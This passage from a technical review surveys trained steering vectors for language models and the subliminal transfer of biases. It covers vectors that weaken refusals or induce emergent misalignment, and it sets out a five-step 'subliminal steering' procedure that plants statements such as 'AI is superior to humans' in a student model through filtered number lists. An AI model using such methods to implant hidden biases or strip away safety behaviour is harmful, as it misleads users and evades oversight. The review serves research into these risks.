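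The model also needs the words it has already written as input. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, had frozen models produce a whole text in a single pass, without feeding any words back. They got no more than one token from one trained vector, but hundreds from two vectors in the right arrangement. In ordinary generation, the model can use the text so far to track its position, and one vector can be enough.

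These counts don't apply directly to steering vectors, because an input embedding has its own position and enters below the first layer, while a steering vector changes the activations of other tokens partway through the network. Evidence from small models suggests steering vectors could hold more. GPT-2 recovered sentences of up to 128 words from an added vector, but Pythia-160M, which is equally wide, recovered at most 80 tokens from an input embedding.

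Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, trained input embeddings for GPT-2 and counted only exact reproductions. They recovered 11 of 20 passages of about 23 tokens and none of 20 passages of about 213 tokens. The texts and training settings differ between these experiments, so the results are only roughly comparable.

### A recovered sentence is not yet a bias

Each GPT-2 vector was trained to recover one sentence, and the model always started from an empty prompt. A multi-word bias has to hold across many questions. A vector for "AI is superior to humans" should change the model's answers to questions about AI, and ideally not its answers to questions about cooking. The recovery test includes no questions, so it cannot distinguish such a vector from one that makes the model produce the same sentence after any prompt.

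The test also provides little evidence about statements that a model would resist. The sentences came from ordinary published text, and GPT-2 had no chat training that might lead it to refuse or qualify a claim. Morgulis and Hewitt's targets, such as the claim that Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple, are short but harder in this respect.

Sastre and Rosá stored passages of text in input embeddings and, with Llama 3.1 8B, recovered all 60 of their test passages exactly. But without fine-tuning the model, they could not get it to use the stored text for anything except reproducing it.

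The trained embedding can interfere with other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues placed it in front of the text it encoded and tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the original text was still in the prompt. Guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions for which the model had to write out its answer, accuracy dropped almost to zero. A random embedding in the same place did little harm, so the damage came from what the embedding had acquired in training.

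To locate the cause, Tarasov and colleagues stopped the other tokens from attending to the embedding in some of the layers. Blocking this attention in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag but stopped the model from reproducing the text. Blocking it only in the late layers, where the embedding received the most attention, had little effect on either. So the same early-layer interactions made the model recite the text and disrupted its performance on other tasks, which the researchers call "brittle steering". Steering vectors added in the middle of a network may behave differently, but they carry a similar risk because their training loss also doesn't measure performance on other tasks.

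## Training on examples of a behaviour instead of one sentence

A behaviour such as power-seeking has no fixed wording, so researchers have to train a vector for it on sample answers. The vector might encode the behaviour or only phrases that recur in the samples. To find out which, researchers ask the steered model new questions, preferably ones whose answers need different words.

One benchmark described below supplies 72 sample answers per vector, or about 7,000 words at roughly 100 words each. A single vector probably can't memorise them all, since the best vectors in the storage experiments made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce only about 1,400 tokens. Training instead favours whatever makes the answers as a whole more likely. That could be the behaviour, but it could equally be a shared vocabulary or a habit of starting with "Yes".

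### Preference training in both directions

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a failure of contrastive vectors. Panickssery and colleagues' method assumes that the activations at an answer's letter represent the behaviour. Cao, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat a question about secretly keeping some buried gold, appended the letter of the greedy answer, and added the contrastive vector for wealth-seeking. The model then recommended honesty, so its activations at the letter evidently didn't represent what it would write next.

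Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains on complete answers. Each training item has a question q, an answer r₁ that shows the behaviour and an answer r₀ that shows the opposite. Write g(r, v) for the change that the vector makes to an answer's log-probability:

g(r, v) = log P(r | q; v) − log P(r | q).

In its one-directional form, the loss is

Loss(v) = −E[log σ(β(g(r₁, v) − g(r₀, v)))],

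where E is an average over the training items, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant that scales the difference. With no vector, the difference is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the vector favours r₁ over r₀. The formula comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for fine-tuning a model's weights on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. BiPO leaves the weights frozen and trains only a vector at one layer.

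The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It therefore falls even if the vector makes r₁, the desired answer, less likely, as long as r₀'s likelihood falls by more. With a plain likelihood objective, the loss falls only if r₁ becomes more likely.

To train both directions, BiPO draws a sign d, either +1 or −1, at each step and uses

Loss(v) = −E[log σ(dβ(g(r₁, dv) − g(r₀, dv)))].

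When d is −1, the method subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite answer. If a vector's effect were exactly proportional to its strength, g(r, −v) would equal −g(r, v), the signs would cancel, and both directions would give the same loss. Training in both directions matters only because real effects are not proportional. It penalises a vector that produces the behaviour when added but does something unrelated when subtracted.

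Cao, Zhang and colleagues tested four personas, along with truthfulness, hallucination and the refusal of harmful requests. GPT-4 scored open-ended answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. These are the scores for Llama 2 7B Chat on four of the behaviours:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
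| Accepting less helpful, harmless and honest goals | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Hallucination | 1.17 | 1.37 | 2.64 |

The model agreed that NATO was a rock band with members from 30 countries when the hallucination vector was added, but corrected the question when it was subtracted. Contrastive vectors moved the persona scores over a narrower range than BiPO vectors did and had little effect on hallucination. The two methods differed most on harmful requests, where a BiPO vector could greatly weaken or strengthen the model's refusals and contrastive vectors couldn't weaken them at all.

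The persona vectors had little effect on general knowledge. Accuracy on a sample of MMLU exam questions stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% without a vector. But most of the changes in behaviour were moderate, and adding the vector for accepting worse goals raised the score for that behaviour by only 0.12.

The best evidence that these vectors captured more than wording is that they worked across languages. Cao, Zhang and colleagues added vectors trained on English answers to Llama2-Chinese-7b-Chat, a version of the same model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions. The vectors still shifted the persona scores when the questions were in Chinese, which recurring English phrases could hardly explain. They also worked in Vicuna, another model fine-tuned from Llama 2. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that reasoning vectors transferred similarly, often keeping part of their benefit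 in closely matched models.

### Five hundred concepts at a time

Tests on a few personas can't show how often such training succeeds. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that generates training and test data for each concept from a short description, such as "terms related to online gambling and casinos". The descriptions come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, each active only occasionally.

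The benchmark has 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each one. For example, when asked for the minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, it compares them to slot machines and roulette chips. Another 72 examples contain the target model's normal answers to other instructions.

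For the test, Wu, Arora and colleagues draw ten instructions from a separate collection, Alpaca-Eval. A language model judges each steered answer on three points, giving each a score of 0, 1 or 2: how well it incorporates the concept (c), whether it addresses the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer full of casino terms that ignores the question therefore scores nothing, although a simple average could give it 1.33. Five of the instructions serve to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result.

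This design directly tests whether a vector's effect transfers to new questions. But many of the concepts are topics or types of vocabulary, so a high score mostly shows that a vector can make the model mention a subject when answering unrelated questions. This is closer to making the model favour a word than to making it assert a statement, and the benchmark doesn't check what the answers claim about gambling.

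In the original comparison, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, while features taken directly from sparse autoencoders did poorly. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes this ranking.

### Preference training without a reference model

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) suspected that the training objective was limiting how well steering vectors worked. Developers usually finish training a chat model on preferences between answers, whereas the likelihood objective trains the vector only on answers to imitate. BiPO uses preferences, but they argued that it keeps the steered model too close to the original. The original model is very unlikely to mention roulette in an answer about fantasy novels, so steering it to do so requires a large change in its behaviour.

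An invented example shows how BiPO's loss causes this. Suppose an unsteered model gives an ordinary answer a log-probability of −100 and an answer containing the concept −300. BiPO's loss depends on how much this gap changes from its starting value. With β at 0.1, narrowing the gap from 200 to 150 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.007. Further training can barely reduce the loss, but with a gap of 150 the model will still practically never write the concept answer.

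Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), compares the probabilities themselves. Let yᶜ be the answer with the concept, y the ordinary answer, and s(·) an answer's average log-probability per token. Then

Δ⁺ = β⁺ s(yᶜ; steered) − s(y; steered),

Δ⁻ = β⁻ s(y; removed) − s(yᶜ; removed),

Loss = −E[log σ(Δ⁺) + log σ(Δ⁻)].

In the Δ⁺ term, the method adds the vector and rewards the concept answer. In the Δ⁻ term, it takes away whatever the residual stream already contains in the vector's direction, replacing h with

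h − max(0, h · v) v / |v|²,

and rewards the ordinary answer. BiPO would instead subtract the vector and demand the opposite behaviour, but "the opposite of casinos" has no obvious meaning.

The weight β⁺ is the unsteered log-probability of y minus that of yᶜ, with a minimum of 1. β⁻ is the same with the two answers swapped. In the invented example, β⁺ is 200, so the concept answer counts 200 times as much as the ordinary one in Δ⁺. If both answers have 100 tokens, Δ⁺ starts at 200 × (−3) + 1 = −599, and the positive half of the loss is about 599. When the concept answer is this improbable, the positive half of RePS is therefore almost a likelihood objective with a very large weight. This is consistent with Wu, Yu and colleagues' later finding of high cosine similarity between RePS-trained and likelihood-trained vectors for the same concept.

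They also varied the steering strength at random during training, while Morgulis and Hewitt fixed it at 1. Varying the strength made the results less sensitive to other training settings. They did the same for the likelihood objective and gave each objective the same tuning budget.

The table gives AxBench scores out of 2. For the two Gemma-3 models, Wu, Yu and colleagues used 100 concepts and allowed longer answers, so those columns aren't directly comparable with the others. A dash means no score was reported for that combination.

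| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
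| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, likelihood | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |

Likelihood-trained vectors scored at least twice as high as contrastive vectors in every column where both appear. The choice between RePS and plain likelihood matters little by comparison, with RePS vectors scoring only 0.01 to 0.10 higher. Repeated runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.05 in their best score, although averages over hundreds of concepts should vary less. With LoReFT, a more flexible type of intervention, the likelihood objective scored higher than RePS in two of six cases, which contradicts the paper's claim that RePS is "consistently" better.

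The difference between the tasks may explain why BiPO scored poorly here but succeeded with personas. A chat model can easily give an ambitious answer to a question about becoming president, so a small push may be enough, but it would almost never put casino terms into an answer about fantasy novels.

Prompting beat the RePS vectors in every case except at layer 10 of the smallest model. LoRA beat the vectors in Gemma-2-2B but mostly did worse than them in the larger models, even though it has more trained parameters. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a wider search over settings might improve LoRA's results.

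RePS and likelihood-trained vectors also failed differently when the strength was much too high. The RePS vector for enjoyable experiences produced rambling but recognisable phrases about joy and sunshine, while the likelihood-trained one produced strings of commas, function words and "delightful". Wu, Yu and colleagues concluded that RePS finds directions for sequences rather than for individual words. That is hard to accept without more evidence, because the two kinds of vector had high cosine similarity and promoted similar words when projected onto the vocabulary.

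In a separate experiment, Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors on 20 explicit rules, such as answering only in Spanish, and subtracted the vectors to prevent the behaviour. This worked best for languages, emojis and exclamation marks, and less well for the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks between paragraphs. They think the successful rules were further from the model's normal answers and so gave training a clearer signal.

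### Learning from a single image

A vector trained on a single example could in principle fit only that example's wording. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) tested this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They wanted the models to stop mentioning objects that aren't in the picture.

Their method first finds an image that the model describes accurately on some attempts and inaccurately on others. The selected picture shows giraffes on a hillside. One of the model's own descriptions serves as the positive example, and another, which adds an ostrich, serves as the negative. Training lowers

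−Σ log P(y⁺ₜ) − Σ log(1 − P(y⁻ₜ)) + penalty,

where y⁺ₜ and y⁻ₜ are the successive tokens of the good and bad descriptions. The penalty keeps the vector near a reference direction, which the method computes by comparing the image with a second image generated from the model's own caption. At run time, the method adds the trained vector to the image's token positions at one layer.

On other images, the share of LLaVA-v1.5's captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image fell from 53.0% to 28.8%. Recall, the share of real objects that the captions included, dropped only from 81.0% to 77.3%. An effect limited to giraffes and ostriches could not explain an improvement across a whole benchmark, so the vector had learned something about describing images in general.

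Part of this may come from the model mentioning fewer things. When Shi and colleagues trained vectors on ten randomly chosen examples instead, the share of faulty captions was about the same as with the selected example (24.6% against 25.8%), but recall was lower (67.4% against 77.6%). One arbitrary example was enough to make the captions more cautious, but those produced with the selected example left out fewer real objects. The penalty also gives the vector information that the two descriptions don't contain, so the result doesn't come from one example alone.

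The layer still mattered. At strengths above 1, the vector reduced hallucination strongly in layers 1–5 but increased it in layers 10–22.

### Conclusions that the training text never states

A stricter test is to train on one kind of answer and ask a question of a completely different kind. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, did this with Gemma 3 12B. Out-of-context reasoning is a model's use of information spread across its training examples to answer questions unlike any of them. They studied three main tasks:

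- In the risk task, the model learned to choose consistently between risky and safe options that carried no such labels. The test was whether it would describe itself as risky or safe.
- In the location task, it learned distances and directions from an unnamed "City 12345" to other cities, and then had to name the city and answer questions about it.
- In the function task, it learned to predict the outputs of a function with a random name, and then had to describe the function in words and code.

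Wang, Engels and colleagues first fine-tuned the model with LoRA at a single layer. They recorded the vectors that the update added to the activations at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about Nelson's fleet. Almost all of these vectors pointed along the same line, which suggests that LoRA had learned something close to a constant steering vector.

They then trained steering vectors from scratch, and these matched or outperformed LoRA on all three tasks. For the risk task they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and for the other two only at the code name. Accuracy on the location task was well above zero only for vectors in a few middle layers.

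LoRA at every layer trains more parameters than LoRA at one layer, but it almost completely failed the final tests for functions and locations, while the single-layer version did much better. Wang, Engels and colleagues think the single-layer version avoided overfitting, which is learning details of the training set that don't carry over to new examples. A steering vector also has few parameters, which may help it generalise for the same reason.

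Their explanation is that the model already represents ideas such as risk and uses these representations in many later computations. On this account, training finds a direction that activates the representation, so the effect appears wherever the model uses the idea. For a model trained to act safely, the direction extracted from LoRA favoured "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. But the vectors for cities and functions had no such readable meaning, and training on the same function from different random starts produced vectors with low cosine similarity. Several directions must therefore have a similar effect, which makes it less plausible that training finds a single existing direction for each concept.

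In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to other behaviours. They used a plain likelihood loss to train vectors on risky choices, code with security flaws, and a game in which the model gets someone to say a secret word. They then asked the steered models questions about themselves, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

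| Trained behaviour | LoRA at one layer | Likelihood-trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.61 |

We would not expect a vector that only favoured the wording of flawed code to make the model call its code insecure. The results are strong evidence of transfer, but many of the questions need only a one-word or numeric answer, so they don't test whether the model can explain its behaviour at length.

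### When the vector generalises too far

Transfer is useful to a researcher who wants the whole behaviour but a problem for one who wants it only in a particular setting. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can cause the same effect.

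In one study, researchers derived steering vectors from a fine-tuned model instead of training them on target text. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations. Adding the resulting vectors to the original model produced coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, which covered subjects far from programming, while the unsteered model produced almost none. Vectors derived from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice also had broad effects.

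The steered model's harmful answers contained less stray programming content than the fine-tuned model's, which suggests the vectors carried more of the general disposition than of the original subject. But both benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a vector that only stopped the model from refusing would also score highly. The results show a broad loss of safety behaviour, but they don't show that the steered model would turn harmful in ordinary conversation.

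Some evidence suggests that vectors trained directly on text can affect a model's behaviour beyond the subject of that text. According to Cao, Lou and colleagues, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) optimised vectors to produce vulnerable code and found that they also led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Other researchers have found that the effects of other kinds of vectors spread much less between subjects.

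In the self-description experiments, the vectors generalised little from one behaviour to the other. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied vectors for risky choices to questions about code security, and vice versa, only 10–22% of answers described the behaviour in question. The likelihood-trained vectors for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of −0.01. Each vector generalised from a behaviour to the model's description of it, but the two did not share a general direction for bad conduct or self-knowledge.

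A vector trained on examples from one subject may also affect answers on other subjects, because the training loss does not penalise this. If every training prompt asks for code, a vector that causes harmful answers only to coding requests can have exactly the same loss as one that causes them everywhere. The narrow vector also requires later layers to combine it with a signal that the current request is about code. There is little reason to expect a narrow vector unless something in training favours it.

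A fixed vector can learn such a condition when the examples require it. Wang and colleagues trained one to make Gemma choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe option otherwise. The steered model chose correctly almost every time on new examples of the same kind, even though they always added the same vector at the last token. They tentatively suggest that the vector makes the attention heads attend to the trigger when it is present. Neither this vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, unlike in the simpler risk task, where the model showed broader self-knowledge.

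The difference lies in the training set, which included prompts where the model should not take risks. BiPO and RePS also train on contrasting answers, but these answer the same questions, and the vector is reversed or removed for the contrast. Neither method trains the vector to have no effect on other subjects when it is added. That would require training on unrelated questions and their normal answers with the vector added.

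## Passing a multi-word bias to a second model through number sequences

A steering vector affects a model only while the researcher is adding it. However, a second model trained on the steered model's text may keep the bias in its weights, even if the text consists entirely of numbers. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from data that a teacher model generated, although the data never visibly mentions the trait.

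Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the cat prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than the original model does, sometimes with replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

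### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

A model writing random numbers still gives some digits higher probabilities than others, and a system prompt changes those probabilities slightly. Hu, Koyejo and Potts measured this change in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using number lists from teacher models prompted to love one of four animals. The loss per token on these lists was 0.516 with the model's default system prompt and 0.410 with the prompt that had produced them. The difference of 0.106 means the animal prompt made each token about 11% more probable on average. A person reading the lists would not notice this difference, but a model fine-tuned on 10,000 of them can learn it.

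Researchers disagree about which numbers carry the signal. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that some numbers are linked to the animal's name. A model has far more tokens than dimensions in its final vector, so raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, perhaps "087". A student that learns to write "087" more often would also favour "owl". But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Schrodi and colleagues (2025) still found the effect after excluding the linked numbers from training. Schrodi and colleagues instead located the signal at positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next numbers. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when the training loss ignored those positions.

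Number sequences don't pass a bias to every model trained on them. Blank and colleagues generated number lists with a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model biased towards cats, and used another language model to remove lists with possible cat references, such as the number 9 for a cat's nine lives. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on the remaining lists. The student of the same size as the teacher, which started from the teacher's own weights, named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0%. In the other four, which had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

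Their explanation is that a student with the teacher's weights can reproduce the teacher's numbers by shifting its activations in the same way, and that this shift also changes what it writes about animals. A different model represents animals differently, so training on the same numbers doesn't produce the same shift. Hu, Koyejo and Potts note, however, that Draganov and colleagues (2026) found some transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

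### Replacing the system prompt with a vector

It is hard to characterise exactly how a system prompt changes a teacher, whereas a steering vector is a single known direction. Morgulis and Hewitt therefore replaced the prompt with a likelihood-trained vector and called the method subliminal steering. It has five steps:

1. Train a vector to make the teacher write the target text, as described in the section on training.
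2. Add the vector to the teacher at the largest strength α at which its replies still follow the number task, and generate 40,000 replies.
3. Keep only replies that consist of 10 to 40 three-digit numbers with one consistent separator.
4. Fine-tune an unsteered copy of the model on 10,000 of these replies for four epochs (passes through the data), using rank-8 LoRA.
5. Ask this student the questions from step 1, without adding any vector.

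A typical prompt in step 2 gives the teacher three or four numbers and asks for exactly 30 more. The filter is more lenient than the prompt and checks only the format. The lists therefore contain no words, but they may not look random, because a strongly steered teacher could favour certain digits or repeat itself and still pass.

Morgulis and Hewitt ran this procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three other chat models: Phi-3-mini, the 3B version of Llama 3.2, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Their targets were the nine animals and eight statements introduced earlier. With four random seeds for each target, this makes 272 steered students. They compared four conditions:

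- **Base:** the original chat model, without fine-tuning.
- **Control:** the model after fine-tuning on numbers from an unbiased teacher.
- **Prompted:** the model after fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher with a biased system prompt.
- **Steered:** the model after fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher with the vector added.

The control matters because training a chat model on thousands of number lists could change its answers for reasons unrelated to the teacher's bias. A bias counts as transferred only if the student shows it more than both the base model and the control model do.

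### What the two measures count

For animals, Morgulis and Hewitt used pick rate, which counts an answer if the animal appears among its first five tokens. This works well for one-word answers, but it would miss "My favourite animal is the owl", where "owl" is the sixth token if each word is one token, and it would count "I hate owls". String matching can also miss related answers. Nief and colleagues found that students of teachers biased towards wolves often answered "wolverine", which a search for "wolf" doesn't count.

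Pick rate also can't distinguish a preference from a habit of writing the word. Blank and colleagues noticed that a strongly steered model named the target animal even when asked for its least favourite. They therefore added such questions to their steering tests and used only strengths at which the model named the target in fewer than 10% of its answers to them. They report that students of a cat-loving teacher never named cats as their least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference.

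For statements, Morgulis and Hewitt measured the per-token probability of the target after each question. This measure can detect a change long before the student writes the statement, but it makes the practical effect hard to judge.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a phrase has six tokens and fine-tuning raises its per-token probability from 0.02 to 0.10. The probability of the whole phrase is the sixth power of that figure:

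| | Per-token probability | Probability of the whole phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.000000000064 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.000001 |

A fivefold rise in the probability of each of its six tokens makes the phrase 5⁶, or 15,625, times as likely, but the student would still write it only once in a million answers. A researcher who collected 5,000 answers would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it at all. For the student to write the phrase half the time, the per-token probability would have to reach 0.89. A chart can therefore show a fivefold rise in per-token probability even when the student's answers barely change.

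As in training, the student is given the correct earlier words at each step of the measurement. After "Barack Obama is the CEO of", a fluent model already predicts a company name, and Apple is an obvious candidate. Fine-tuning that made "Apple" more likely at that point would raise the per-token figure even if the student had become no more likely to start the sentence.

### What reached the students

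Steering the teacher worked better than prompting it for both kinds of target in all four models. Morgulis and Hewitt found that students of steered teachers picked the target animal substantially more often than students of prompted teachers. Prompted teachers passed on a clear animal preference only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

For statements, the steered students consistently gave the target a higher per-token probability than the base and control models did, though the probability stayed fairly low. Prompting failed to transfer the statements. Morgulis and Hewitt didn't expect the exact statements to appear in the students' answers, and they describe the result as a shift that makes the bias easier to elicit. The experiment shows that number lists can make a student more likely to write a chosen sentence, but not that the student would assert the sentence in conversation or argue in its own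 words that AI is superior to humans.

Morgulis and Hewitt attribute the low probabilities to the student's existing expectations and safety training, which they think suppress a bias present internally. Safety training may explain this for the harmful statements in their set, but it is a less natural explanation for "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", which is false but not harmful. They also speculate that models with lighter safety training would be more susceptible. Running the same experiment on a model before and after its safety training would test this.

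The four conditions also don't show how specific the effect is. Most of the eight statements are claims or advice that a chat model would normally avoid. If training on a steered teacher's numbers made a student generally less cautious, the probability of all eight might rise together. The control can't detect this because its teacher had no bias. A better comparison would measure the probability of "AI is superior to humans" in students whose teachers had a vector for a different statement.

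### Was the comparison with prompting fair?

The steered teacher had some advantages over the prompted one. Morgulis and Hewitt trained each vector on the same questions they later asked the student, so a student that moves in the vector's direction should favour the target on those questions. The student's own training data contained only numbers, so its answers are still evidence of transfer. But results on these questions may overstate how widely the bias appears, and new or reworded questions would have been a stricter test.

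Morgulis and Hewitt also adjusted the vector's strength, but they judged it by the teacher's output and not the student's bias, so they didn't select for the result they wanted. However, they made no equivalent adjustment to the system prompt, which had a fixed wording. To put equal effort into the prompt, they would have had to try several and keep the strongest that still gave well-formed lists. The choice of setup can matter. They note, for example, that Schrodi and colleagues' version of prompted subliminal learning gives the strongest transfer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

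The largest problem is that the prompt for statements told the teacher to answer every query with the statement. A teacher that obeyed would write "AI is superior to humans" instead of a list of numbers, and the filter would discard the reply. The remaining lists came from replies in which the teacher did not fully follow the instruction, so the bias was probably weakest in them. The animal prompt doesn't have this conflict, because a teacher told that it loves owls can still write numbers. A closer equivalent for statements would tell the teacher that it firmly believes AI is superior to humans and thinks about this all the time.

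Other results suggest that prompted teachers can pass on more than a favourite word. Blank and colleagues gave teachers system prompts telling them to behave like a pirate or to love writing haiku, then trained students on number lists the teachers generated. The pirate student introduced itself as a captain and "scourge of the seven seas", whereas the original model said it was Qwen from Alibaba Cloud. When asked to describe a river, the haiku student wrote three short lines of verse, whereas the original model began an encyclopaedia-style explanation.

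These are multi-word biases in the behavioural sense, and they appeared openly in the students' answers. Morgulis and Hewitt's claim that prompting transfers only simple biases therefore applies to their statements and prompt, not to every complex trait. A pirate's manner of speaking may also be easier to transfer than a specific claim, because many different words can express it and the student can show it in answer to almost any question.

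### Other steered teachers

Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with contrastive vectors, each computed from 100 pairs of prompts. Five of the vectors gave the teacher a clear trait: happiness, pirate speech, Shakespearean language, an interest in nature, and conciseness. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang worked less than 20% of the time. The researchers added each vector at a single layer, had the teacher write number lists, and fine-tuned students on those lists.

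A language model then judged whether the students' answers to ordinary questions had shifted towards the trait. The better a vector had worked on the teacher, the more its trait appeared in the student. So the vector has to work on the teacher, but it doesn't have to come from training on target text. For statements, the quality of the original vector therefore limits what a student can acquire.

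*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also reports that a steered teacher can produce subliminal data, and finds that students of steered teachers imitate the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers do not. This conflicts with Blank and colleagues, who argue that a prompted teacher behaves much like a steered one and that its student learns a similar vector. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at several strengths and trained students on benign data to measure how much of the teacher's behaviour transfers.

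### Variation between runs and models

Morgulis and Hewitt found that subliminal steering could transfer the same target strongly with one random seed and weakly or not at all with another. No seed was consistently better across targets, so choosing a particular seed doesn't fix the problem. They also caution that some models seem largely resistant to subliminal learning, although better training settings might change this.

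Prompted teachers give variable results too. The 67.7% figure for Blank and colleagues' cat-loving students is an average over six seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.0% to 86.4%. Nief and colleagues varied the seed for generating the lists separately from the seed for training the student, and found that the lists explained most of the variation. If the same holds for steered teachers, training more students on one set of lists would make the results look more reliable than they are, and researchers should generate new lists for each run.

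Transfer also depends on how the teacher chooses its numbers. Nief and colleagues got the strongest transfer with cats as the target when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, but more random choices worked better for eagles. They suspect that a teacher's preference is sometimes spread over several digits, which a list of only the most probable digits would hide. Morgulis and Hewitt sampled all their lists at the same level of randomness, which may have suited some targets better than others.

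Nief and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they tested cats, eagles and wolves, but Blank and colleagues found that some animal preferences did transfer in the same model. A negative result for a few animals is therefore weak evidence that a model is incapable of subliminal learning.

### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA because the effect first grew and then shrank as the LoRA rank increased, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of answers in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the target animal after training on number lists from a prompted teacher.

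| Animal | No fine-tuning | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

The best rank differs widely between animals. An experiment only at rank 8, the rank Cloud and colleagues used for their open models, would show a strong effect for cats but miss most of the effect for eagles. Morgulis and Hewitt also used rank 8 for their main results, so their prompted condition may underestimate the effect prompting can have with other settings.

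However, Nief and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank they compared, which could by itself produce the rise and fall. A LoRA update BA of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices, and they didn't scale the sum down at higher ranks. The same learning rate can therefore change the weights much more at rank 256 than at rank 2, so it might be too low for small ranks and too high for large ones. Morgulis and Hewitt cite later work by Feng (2026), who found subliminal learning at every LoRA rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data for each. The curve therefore looks more like a result of the chosen settings than a basic property of LoRA.

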